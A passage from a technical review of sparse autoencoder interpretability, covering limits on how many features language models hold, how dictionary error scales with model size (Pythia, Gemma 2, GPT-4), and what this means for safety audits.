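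For curved features, Zaher and colleagues propose dictionaries whose entries act as local maps of the surface, with directions that change from place to place. They also propose replacing squared error with a measure of how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. They did not test either idea and leave both to future work. Local maps would be harder to interpret than an ordinary dictionary, in which a latent has the same direction wherever it is active, so a person can study it once and recognize it elsewhere. With local maps, an auditor would also need to know how the directions in one region correspond to those in the next.

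## How many features a model of a given size can hold

The required dictionary size depends on how many features the model has. Researchers can't count these directly, but they can calculate limits on their number. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its dimension d, provided that few are active at once. A model can compute fewer features than it can store, because its parameters have to specify how to compute each one. Under assumptions that real models may not meet, the number of features a model computes can grow much faster than d, but no faster than its parameter count.

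### Room for directions

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, at a rate that depends on how much overlap (dot product) is allowed between any two. A standard argument about random directions shows that the 3,584-dimensional space of Gemma 2 9B has room for at least about 7,800 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and at least about 4 quadrillion with overlaps below 0.2. Doubling the dimension squares both numbers.

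An activation can also carry enough information to specify which features are active. Shi and colleagues point out that dimension alone doesn't limit how much information an activation can hold, because a single number with unlimited precision could encode any message. If each of Gemma's 3,584 coordinates held 16 usable bits, an activation would hold about 57,000 bits, far more than the roughly 2,500 needed to specify which 100 of a billion features are active.

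Neither calculation shows that the rest of the model could read the features, because directions that barely overlap in pairs can still interfere badly when many are added together.

### Reading features back

The simplest way to read a feature is with a linear probe, a vector whose dot product with the activation should equal the feature's strength. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that activations are sums of feature directions. The second is that linear probes can recover the features from those sums, which is a stronger claim and requires more dimensions.

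Suppose a model has m features, at most k are active at once, and no strength exceeds 1. If each feature's probe overlaps every other feature's direction by at most ε/k, the active features can change a reading by at most ε in total. Random directions achieve overlaps this small when the dimension d is proportional to k² log m, which grows quadratically with the number of features active at once but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

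Garg and colleagues prove that d must grow almost as fast as k² even when the probes are chosen separately from the directions and both are chosen as well as possible. Separate probes can remove the interference between two features. If "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions, a cat probe perpendicular to "happy" and a happy probe perpendicular to "cat" still read both features perfectly. With many features, this is only possible if d is large enough. The proof uses a table of the overlaps between all m probes and all m directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each probe reads its own feature. The table's rank is at most d, so if d is too small, some entries off the diagonal must be large. At least one probe then overlaps noticeably with many other features, and enough of those overlaps have the same sign that activating k features at once spoils the reading.

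This limit applies to a probe that has to work for every combination of features, including the k features that interfere with it most. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) only requires the probes to work with high probability for any one given combination when the directions are random. Positive and negative interference then partly cancel, and d only has to grow in proportion to k log m. The table shows how many dimensions are enough for a million features if every reading has to be within 0.5 of the true strength. The middle column comes from the standard random construction and the last from Vompa's formula without noise.

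| Features active at once | Dimensions for every combination | Dimensions for one given combination, with 99% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 220 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 2.2 million | 15,000 |

The number of features that the same formula guarantees room for depends heavily on sparsity. With 3,584 dimensions and 20 active features, it is about 27 million. With 40 active features, it is only about 370, fewer than the number of dimensions. These numbers are lower bounds, so a well-chosen arrangement could hold more features. They also assume that the features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. In a real model, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, and their interference may even help the model recognize both.

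A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation needs far fewer dimensions than a linear probe in the worst case. One such decoder finds the feature strengths that reproduce the activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the feature directions are suitable, it exactly recovers every combination of k features with d proportional to k log(m/k). Ten times as many active features then require about ten times as many dimensions, whereas linear probes require almost a hundred times as many. Shi and colleagues stress that small overlaps between pairs of directions aren't enough to make them suitable, because several directions can still cancel when added.

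It is unclear whether language models read their own features by searching. A neuron in the next layer takes a dot product, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues show that the offset and nonlinear function don't substantially reduce the number of dimensions needed in the worst case. However, Vompa cites a proof that transformers can search iteratively over several steps, so a language model might pack its features too densely for the one-step encoder of an ordinary SAE to read. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search, which barely reduced the nonlinear error. This is some evidence against such dense packing, but their search used a dictionary trained for an ordinary encoder.

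### Why computing features takes parameters

A layer can store only the features that earlier layers have computed. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how large a network must be to compute m features when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. In their main task, the network receives true-or-false features and must compute, for each of m specified pairs, whether both features are true. In another, it must rearrange its inputs into a specified order.

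The proof counts the functions the network might have to compute. Since the architecture is fixed, only the parameters determine which function it computes. To be able to compute any of F functions, the network needs at least F parameter settings, which take log₂ F bits to distinguish. For example, three outputs can appear in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so choosing among them takes 3 bits. For m outputs there are m! orders, which take about m log₂ m bits when m is large. A thousand outputs take about 8,500 bits, or 8.5 bits per output.

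Adler and Shavit present the proof as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice tells Bob an order by sending him the parameters of a network that produces it. Bob runs the network on every input and works out the order from the outputs. If the parameters usually took fewer bits than the order itself, Alice and Bob could shorten almost every possible message, which is impossible. The argument also covers networks that make mistakes on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is below one half. In that case Alice uses only orders that differ from one another on many inputs, so Bob can still identify the one closest to the network's outputs.

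If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, computing m features takes on the order of m log m parameters. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so a network with a few such layers can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. That is far more than d, but far fewer than the number of features the layer could store, which is exponential in d.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. The simplest version assigns each output a random set of neurons and sends both of the output's inputs to them. An offset of −1 keeps these neurons at zero unless both inputs are true. The random sets overlap slightly, and later steps average out and remove the interference. The design handles at most two active inputs, and allowing more makes the required network exponentially larger. Adler and Shavit mention later work that found the same kind of routing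 in small trained networks, but there is no evidence that large models operate near the limit. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network for computing pairs, reports that the trained network stayed well away from the theoretical limits because the researchers restricted its neurons but gave it plenty of parameters.

### A worked case with 70 billion parameters

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and set every constant in the bound to one. The largest number of features then satisfies

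m log₂ m = 70 billion

For m = 2 billion, log₂ m is about 31, so the left side is 62 billion. The solution is slightly higher, at about 2.3 billion features. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about 250 million features, so a model with ten times as many parameters can hold about nine times as many features.

The ratio is more informative than the figure of 2 billion, which is not an estimate for any real model. Setting the constants to one means assuming that each parameter holds one bit. At 16 bits each, the figure would be about 32 billion. The factor log m also comes from requiring the network to be able to produce its outputs in any order. If the order doesn't matter and the network may make some mistakes, Adler and Shavit can prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to m.

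A more basic problem is that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family, whereas a trained model computes only one. Shi and colleagues emphasize that the bound does not limit a single specialized function. They describe a network by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs, yet the network's width grows only as the square root of the number of inputs, apart from logarithmic factors that can be large. It can be this small because "all pairs" takes much less information to specify than a long, arbitrary list of pairs. If many of a language model's features follow regular patterns, the model could compute more of them than the worked case allows. It could also compute far fewer, because a model may not use all of its capacity.

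Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the bound to language models but don't attempt a proof. If training on differently shuffled versions of a text always produced substantially different models, the parameters would need enough bits to distinguish the shuffles. At current scales, this premise can't hold for all shuffles. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens. Distinguishing every order of that many tokens would take trillions of bits, but a model with 6.4 billion parameters at 16 bits each holds only about 100 billion bits.

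Where the assumptions hold, the number of features a model computes can grow faster than the dimension d of its layers, but not faster than its number of parameters. Doubling d quadruples the weights in a square layer, so the layer could compute nearly twice as many features per dimension. Researchers often set a dictionary's width to a fixed multiple of d. If models used all their capacity, such a dictionary would cover a smaller share of the features in larger models.

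### Red triangles

This limit applies only to features, which a model can combine to represent far more concepts. It can represent a red triangle, for example, by adding the directions for "red" and "triangle", without a separate feature for the combination. Suppose a model describes an object by 20 attributes, such as color and shape, with 10 possible values for each. It needs only 200 features to represent 10²⁰ combinations, billions of times more than the 2 billion features in the worked case.

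*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on Anthropic's website, distinguishes this kind of composition from superposition. The two differ in how they generalize and in what a linear function can compute from them. Composition lets a model represent a red triangle even if its training data contained only red squares and blue triangles, a benefit that superposition alone does not provide.

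A model that represents a red triangle by adding its "red" and "triangle" directions still needs a nonlinear step to compute a feature for red triangles. A linear probe that adds the strengths of "red" and "triangle" gives 2 for a red triangle, 1 for a red square, 1 for a blue triangle and 0 for a blue square. A threshold at 1.5 would then separate the red triangle from the other three. No linear probe can give 1 for the red triangle and 0 for the others, because its readings for the red triangle and the blue square must have the same total as its readings for the red square and the blue triangle, and here those totals would be 1 and 0.

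If red triangles matter only because they are red and because they are triangles, the model doesn't need to compute anything specific to the combination. If it also has to recognize a red triangle as a warning sign, it does, and specifying many such exceptions takes parameters. Adler and Shavit's limit is therefore relevant to combinations that have their own consequences, not to every combination a person can name.

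Simple addition also fails when a scene has several objects. A red triangle beside a blue square gives the same sum as a blue triangle beside a red square. To tell them apart, a model has to record which color belongs to which shape. It could label each object with a separate component, which might have no meaning that a person could recognize from the text. Some of what a dictionary has to explain may therefore be such labels rather than concepts.

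Finding a probe for red triangles wouldn't show that the model uses the combination of red and triangle as a unit. Hänni and colleagues proved, according to Shi and colleagues, that even suitable random one-layer networks make the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable. If every readable property counted as a feature, the number of features would grow with the number of possible combinations, and the parameter limit would not apply. Researchers who want a count that reflects the model's own computation have to test whether later layers respond specifically to the combination.

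### The quantization model

A limit on how many features a model can hold doesn't show how many it learns. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, C, a model with N parameters learns about N/C quanta, so the number of quanta grows in direct proportion to the size of the model.

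The rest of the theory uses the same calculation as the rarity explanation for SAEs, with quanta in place of features, so the quanta that the model lacks add a loss proportional to N^−α. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for the six smallest Pythia models. With that exponent, a model ten times as large would learn ten times as many quanta, but its loss would be only 17% lower because most of the new quanta would rarely be useful.

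They tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks of varying frequency. In each subtask, a network had to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Networks usually went from failure to success on a subtask over a narrow range of sizes, but averaging over all subtasks produced a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

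The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens depends on many quanta at once. They also grouped tokens by their gradients and tentatively found that the group sizes followed a power law consistent with the measured exponent.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports the frequencies in the quantization model. However, it suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, so a model may not have a definite number of learned quanta at any given moment. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly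 it falls with training steps.

None of this evidence directly tests whether the number of quanta is proportional to N. That proportionality follows from assuming that every quantum takes the same number of parameters. Later quanta might need fewer if they reuse earlier ones, or more if the rare ones are complicated. The amount of training data may also set the limit. If a model needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum, the number it learns grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(1+α), slightly more slowly than the data itself. A quantum also isn't necessarily a feature, since a single skill could use many features or only a new connection between old ones.

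### More features or less interference

A larger model could also predict better without learning any new features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to compress many sparse features into d dimensions and recover them. They controlled how much superposition the networks used by changing a term in the training rule that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

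With weak superposition, the networks represented roughly the d most common features and dropped the rest. The loss came from the missing features and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the networks represented all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between directions spread over d dimensions averages about 1/d, so the loss fell as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster only when frequencies dropped steeply, with α above about 0.5.

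Even with strong superposition, some features were represented better than others. About d²/2 features had long, nearly perpendicular directions, and the others had shorter directions with larger overlaps. Geometry suggests this number, because a space with d dimensions can hold at most d(d + 1)/2 directions that all overlap equally. By this rule, 45 dimensions are enough for a thousand well-separated features, and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B are enough for about 6.4 million.

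Liu and colleagues compared the toy results with four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term that falls as a power of d, and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88. Liu and colleagues also examined each model's final matrix, which has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and found that the squared overlaps between these directions averaged roughly 1/d.

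We can learn little from this evidence about how many features models have. The comparison treats tokens as the features, so the number of features depends on the vocabulary and doesn't grow with the model. Random directions would also have squared overlaps averaging 1/d, so that result doesn't show that training arranged the directions specially. Most models have vocabularies much smaller than d²/2, so the comparison doesn't test that limit. Shi and colleagues add that we can't identify the cause of the loss from matching exponents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that transformer layers must contribute some of the loss, and expect this part to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly made models deeper.

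The theories predict very different numbers of features for a model with ten times the parameters. In the models that Liu and colleagues used for their Chinchilla estimate, parameters grow as d^2.52, so d would be about 2.5 times as large.

| Theory | What it counts | Change with ten times the parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packing of directions | Nearly perpendicular directions that fit in one layer | Old number to the power 2.5 |
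| Adler and Shavit | Features the model can compute, at most | About 9 times |
| Quantization model | Quanta the model learns | 10 times, or about 8 times if data are the limit and also grow tenfold |
| Weak superposition | Features represented in one layer | 2.5 times |
| Strong superposition | Well-separated features in one layer, at most | About 6 times |
| Strong superposition | All features represented in one layer | No change if the smaller model already represents them all |

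Measurements of loss alone can't show which answer is right, because the quantization model and strong superposition both predict a power law. Comparing the measured exponents doesn't settle the question either. Converted to parameter count, Liu and colleagues' exponent is about 0.36, more than four times the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, although both studies included Pythia models. Much of the gap probably comes from the constant in Liu and colleagues' fit, since subtracting a constant makes the remaining loss fall faster. A larger model's lower loss could therefore come from ten times as many features, or from the same features with less interference between them.

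## Whether larger models need disproportionately larger dictionaries

If a larger model had ten times as many features as a smaller one, researchers could perhaps keep up by making their dictionaries ten times as wide, but there is a more pessimistic argument that this won't be enough. It has three premises: larger models represent more features, the number of latents needed to reach a given residual grows faster than the models' parameters or capabilities, and safety claims based on dictionaries need the residual to be small. If all three are true, such claims become harder to support with each generation of models.

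Growth in proportion to parameters is a useful dividing line because of the compute needed to train dictionaries. Suppose one model has ten times the parameters of another, has activations about 2.5 times as long, and needs ten times as many latents. If the dictionary's training tokens grow with the number of latents as they do for GPT-4, they increase about 4.5-fold. Training a dictionary for one layer then takes about 10 × 2.5 × 4.5, or 112 times the compute. Pretraining the larger model takes about 100 times the compute if its developer also uses ten times as much text, so the dictionary's compute stays a roughly constant share of the model's. If the latents needed grow faster than parameters, that share rises as models grow.

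### Whether larger models have more features

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that GPT-4 would need a large number of features because its capabilities are so broad. That is plausible, but theories of how models use their capacity differ on whether a model with ten times the parameters has ten times as many features or the same features with less interference. Counting latents can't resolve this, because researchers choose the dictionary's width and feature splitting inflates the count.

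Latents that recur when researchers retrain a dictionary are better candidates for features. Delisle and Tan measured the share of latents that recur for models of different sizes. In the Pythia family, the share rose from 47% at 70 million parameters to 62% at 6.9 billion. In Llama 3.1, it fell from 66% at 8 billion parameters to 56% at 70 billion. Every dictionary had four latents per activation dimension, so the number of recurring latents depends partly on that choice.

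These changing shares give no reason to expect latent counts to be equally distorted in small and large models. The premise remains likely but unmeasured. An auditor does not have to rely on it, because the practical question is how many latents a dictionary needs, whatever they represent.

### The comparison within the GPT-4 family

The main direct evidence comes from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models of increasing size, including GPT-4, that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They took activations five-sixths of the way through each model and fixed the number of active latents at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their width exponents were worse, so error also fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

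The shared training set-up makes this a cleaner comparison than one between models from different developers. But OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, so outsiders can't calculate how many more latents each tenfold increase in parameters requires. The number of latents could be growing more slowly than the number of parameters, in proportion to it, or faster. The comparison also covers only one layer per model. In Gemma 2, the exponent varies so much between layers that a comparison at another depth might give a different result.

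The fixed number of active latents, k, is a more serious problem. If a larger model has more features active on each token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them, and the error rises even if the dictionary contains every feature. A fixed k could also explain the worse exponents. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, the exponent falls from 0.20 to 0.16 when k falls from about 78 to 30. If a larger model had 2.6 times as many features active on each token, keeping k at 32 might have much the same effect as cutting k by that factor in a single model. Repeating the comparison with k growing alongside the model would test this, but nobody has published such a test.

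### Why a small fall in the exponent matters

A modest change in the exponent can have a huge effect on the width needed. Suppose the reducible error is 1.5 n^−a, where n is the width and a the exponent, and the target for that error is 0.1. The width needed is then

n = (1.5 / 0.1)^(1/a) = 15^(1/a)

With an exponent of 0.20, the width needed is 15 to the power 5, or about 760,000 latents. With 0.16, it is 15 to the power 6.25, or about 22 million, which is 30 times as many. The multiple is larger for stricter targets. At a target of 0.05, the same fall in the exponent multiplies the width by 70.

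A worse exponent doesn't by itself mean that dictionaries must grow faster than parameters, though. The table shows an invented series of models. Each has ten times the parameters of the previous one and an exponent 0.02 lower, while the constant stays at 1.5 and the target at 0.1.

| Parameters, relative to the first model | Width exponent | Latents needed | Increase over the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
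| 1 | 0.20 | 760,000 | |
| 10 | 0.18 | 3.4 million | 4.5 times |
| 100 | 0.16 | 22 million | 6.6 times |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 250 million | 11 times |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 6.3 billion | 25 times |

The dictionaries at first grow more slowly than the models and later much faster. If the exponent keeps falling at a steady rate, the pessimistic argument is eventually right, but it could be wrong for every model researchers have compared so far. If the exponent levels off, the number of latents needed may never grow faster than the number of parameters. Researchers would need exponents for several models of known size to tell which case applies.

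### Pythia from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on four of EleutherAI's Pythia models, whose sizes are public. For each model they used the middle layer, 64 active latents and four latents per activation dimension. The table compares the SAEs' content error, which leaves out the first principal component (PC1), with the error from describing each token by its 64 best principal components.

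| Pythia model | Activation dimension | Latents | Content error, SAE | Content error, principal components | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 512 | 2,048 | 11.3% | 21.1% | 0.176 |
| 160 million | 768 | 3,072 | 14.9% | 30.4% | 0.159 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 8,192 | 22.7% | 52.8% | 0.108 |
| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 16,384 | 28.4% | 63.9% | 0.238 |

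Content error rises steadily with model size, even though the largest model's dictionary is eight times as wide as the smallest's. The differences between model sizes are far larger than those between training runs. Total error would give the opposite impression, because it falls from 2.0% in the smallest model to 1.3% in the largest as PC1 takes up more of the variance.

The fixed number of active latents may explain much of the trend here too. Sixty-four latents equal 12.5% of the activation dimension in the smallest model but only 1.6% in the largest. The error from principal components, which involve no learned dictionary, shows the same steep rise. The SAE's error is 55% of theirs in the smallest model and 44% in the largest (on a slightly different sample of text), so the SAE does better relative to principal components as the model grows. Larger models' activations evidently spread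 over more directions, so any description with 64 parts captures less of them.

A separate test on GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how much the choice of k matters. When Delisle and Tan varied one setting at a time, content error changed as follows:

| Setting changed | Half the usual value | Usual value | Double the usual value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active latents (usually 64) | 18.3% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
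| Width (usually 3,072) | 17.6% | 14.9% | 13.1% |

Each doubling of k therefore cut the error by about 19% to 24%, and each doubling of the width cut it by 12% to 15%. If the largest Pythia model responded similarly, raising k in proportion to the activation dimension, from 64 to 512, would lower its content error from 28% to between 12% and 15%. That would close most of the gap with the smallest model, whose error is 11%.

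The same figures give a rough estimate of how many latents would close the gap entirely. With k fixed at 64, the 6.9-billion-parameter model would need a dictionary 360 to 1,100 times as wide as the one for the 70-million-parameter model. Since the larger model has about 100 times as many parameters, latents would have to grow considerably faster than parameters. With k raised to 512, a dictionary 12 to 40 times as wide would be enough, so latents would grow more slowly than parameters. These estimates extrapolate from a small test on GPT-2 to a different, much larger model and to settings well beyond those tested. But they show that whether latents must grow faster than parameters can depend on what researchers hold fixed.

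Raising k from 64 to 512 also makes each explanation eight times as long. Nobody has measured how many features are really active on each token, so it is unclear whether the longer explanations are a flaw in the method or an accurate reflection of the model.

Training length could also exaggerate the trend. All four dictionaries trained on the same 5 million activations for about 16 passes. By the GPT-4 estimate, a dictionary eight times as wide needs almost four times as many tokens to converge, so the largest model's dictionary probably stopped furthest from the lowest error it could reach. The text consisted of Wikipedia paragraphs of at most 128 tokens, which leave out much of what distinguishes a large model from a small one.

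The effect on predictions doesn't follow the same steady trend. When the reconstruction replaced the activation, loss rose less in the 1.4-billion-parameter model than in the two smaller ones, and rose most in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That last increase is large relative to how slowly loss improves as models grow. With the reconstruction in place, the largest model's loss is 3.205 nats, slightly above the 3.190 of the unmodified 1.4-billion-parameter model, so replacing activations at one layer removes the whole benefit of nearly five times as many parameters. The same replacement in the 1.4-billion-parameter model removes only about 14% of its advantage over the 160-million-parameter one. This fits the pessimistic argument, but the contrast depends heavily on a single model.

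### Two sizes of Gemma 2

The effect is much smaller in Gemma 2. Delisle and Tan found a content error of 20.8% for the 2B model and 21.7% for the 9B model. The larger model's loss also rose slightly less when the reconstruction replaced its activations (0.080 nats, compared with 0.089), and it kept about two-thirds of its advantage over the smaller model. The activation dimension grows only from 2,304 to 3,584, so a fixed k disadvantages the larger model less than in the Pythia comparison. The range of sizes is also too narrow to rule out a slow trend.

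Zaher and colleagues estimated width exponents for every layer of the 2B and 9B models but did not claim that the larger one scales worse. The exponent is roughly 0.15 in both models five-sixths of the way through the layers, the depth used for the GPT-4 comparison. Their equation linking exponents to curvature, when fitted to the 2B model, explained 92% of the variation across the 9B model's layers. An equation of the same form fitted to the 9B model itself explained 93%. If size had a large effect of its own, the 2B equation's predictions for the 9B model would have been consistently too high or too low. Size could still matter indirectly if larger models had more strongly curved activations.

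The two models' dictionaries span different ranges of width. Most layers of the 2B model have dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, while most layers of the 9B model have dictionaries with about 16,000 and 131,000. When error approaches a floor, an exponent fitted without a floor is lower over a wider range of widths. On the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted at layer 20 of the 9B model, the exponent is 0.111 over the narrower range and 0.104 over the wider one, so the choice of widths alone could make the larger model look about 7% worse. Uneven training adds uncertainty. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider dictionary had a higher error than the narrower one, which full training should prevent.

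Fits that include an error floor give some evidence that the larger model scales worse. Zaher and colleagues found exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 in the 2B model, while Engels and colleagues estimated 0.317 at layer 20 of the 9B model. But the two studies used different text and measured error differently, and layer 20 represents the 9B model poorly because it had the lowest of the three exponents Zaher and colleagues found there.

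GPT-4, the only much larger model available for comparison, has a lower exponent than either Gemma model at the same relative depth when all three are fitted without a floor. This matches the trend within the GPT-4 family, although the SAEs also differ in design and training.

Google's later collection of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, covers a wider range of model sizes. But total error in these dictionaries typically understates content error by about half, so researchers would first have to measure content error for each model. They would also need to match the dictionaries by relative depth and training length, and try more than one rule for how k grows with the model.

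### Parameters and capability

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Newer models are generally more capable than older ones of the same size because developers train them on more and better text. The implications of the pessimistic argument therefore depend on whether parameter count or capability determines how many latents a model needs. If parameter count does, developers can improve a model of fixed size without making it harder to explain. If capability does, a more capable model would need a larger dictionary even at the same size.

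We can't use the GPT-4 family to separate the effects of size and capability, because its models shared a training set-up and presumably became more capable as they grew. Delisle and Tan's experiments offer a better comparison, between Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 activation dimensions, and both were tested at the same layer with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in 2024, more than a year after Pythia, and trained it on far more text. Llama's content error was lower than Pythia's, at 25.5% compared with 28.4%, whereas we would expect it to be higher if capability made activations harder to reconstruct. Llama's loss also rose less than half as much as Pythia's when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

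Other models of about this size follow the same pattern when PC1 bypasses the SAE and so no longer interferes with training. Content error was highest for Pythia-6.9B, the oldest and least capable of the four, at 27.8%. It was 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 21.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 21.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

Four models from four developers are a small sample, and they differ in tokenizers, architecture and training data as well as capability. The dictionaries were also too small to test the prediction properly. With 16,384 latents or fewer, an SAE learns mostly common features, such as grammar and broad topics, which a weaker model may represent as well as a stronger one. Most of the features that a newer model has and an older one lacks are probably rarer. Those features contribute little to the variance, so a small dictionary could miss nearly all of them without its error rising noticeably.

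A more capable model of the same size could have more rare features while its measured residual stays almost the same. If a model's parameters limit how many features it can compute, the number can't keep growing at a fixed size, but nobody knows how close current models are to such a limit. One could test for this growth by training equally wide dictionaries on an old and a new model of the same size, then counting how many concepts from a fixed list have latents in each. The list would need to include rare concepts that only the newer model has learned.

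### Which safety claims need a small residual

The last premise is true of only some safety claims. An auditor who says that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users is making a claim about the whole model. If a quarter of the variance is unexplained, the mechanism could be in that quarter. The same problem arises with the claim that a list of latents gives the full reason for an answer, although there the unexplained part has to be small only on that prompt. For such claims, the case for complete explanation is strong, and slow progress on the residual is a serious obstacle.

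Even a dictionary with a small residual can miss a rare harmful feature. Such a feature might appear once in a million tokens and make up 10% of the activation's variance when it does. It would then contribute one ten-millionth of the total variance, so adding it to the dictionary would lower the FVU by 0.00001 percentage points. A dictionary could reach any realistic FVU target without it. Whether the dictionary includes the feature depends more on its frequency. By the threshold that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need about a million live latents to have an even chance of including it.

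To support a claim that nothing dangerous is missing, a dictionary has to cover features down to some frequency, which could take far more latents than reaching a low FVU. The growth argument therefore uses the wrong target if it is based only on the number of latents needed for a fixed FVU. The number needed for coverage would also depend on how often the dangerous behavior appears in the SAE's training text. An auditor can sometimes change that text, for example by using chats to study refusal, and so may be able to study one kind of behavior in a much larger model without a proportionally larger dictionary.

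Targeted use sets a more modest aim, such as detecting a known danger, finding a few unexpected mechanisms or changing a particular behavior. For detection, Delisle and Tan compared a classifier trained on the 100 most informative latents with one trained on the full activation, using four tasks that involved classifying the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text. The full activation gave better average accuracy in all eight models they tested:

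| Subject model | Content error | Accuracy, 100 latents | Accuracy, full activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.7% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.4% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% | 82.0% | 86.2% |

Models with larger content error tend to lose more accuracy when the classifier uses latents (the correlation across all eight models is about 0.9). The residual may therefore contain useful information about these concepts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because carrying PC1 around the SAE cut Qwen's content error by a third and recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Limiting the classifier to 100 latents may also reduce accuracy more in models that spread a concept over many latents. Whatever the cause, an auditor with labelled examples can avoid the problem by using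 the full activation, and the resources this takes depend little on the size of the dictionary.

Changing a behavior also depends on more than the size of the residual. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by replacing the values of five latents with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They left the reconstruction error in place. An edit counted as a success only if a similar change to a different noun did not change the verb. When they chose the five from the 50 latents whose removal most damaged predictions, none of the edits worked in Pythia-1.4B. When they excluded latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, 32% worked. The dictionary and its residual were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better latents. In Gemma-2-2B, whose content error was almost as high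 as Pythia-1.4B's, about 65% of the edits worked with either ranking.

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown dangers, a use that is harder to place on either side. A partial dictionary can help. If it has latents for 30% of the mechanisms an auditor would want to know about, the auditor may discover those and can then test them with other methods, but can't tell from the dictionary that the other 70% exist. If models gain features faster than researchers can widen their dictionaries, the share an auditor can discover shrinks, but each discovery is still useful. The growth argument therefore weakens a claim that a model has no hidden dangers much more than it weakens the case for looking for them.
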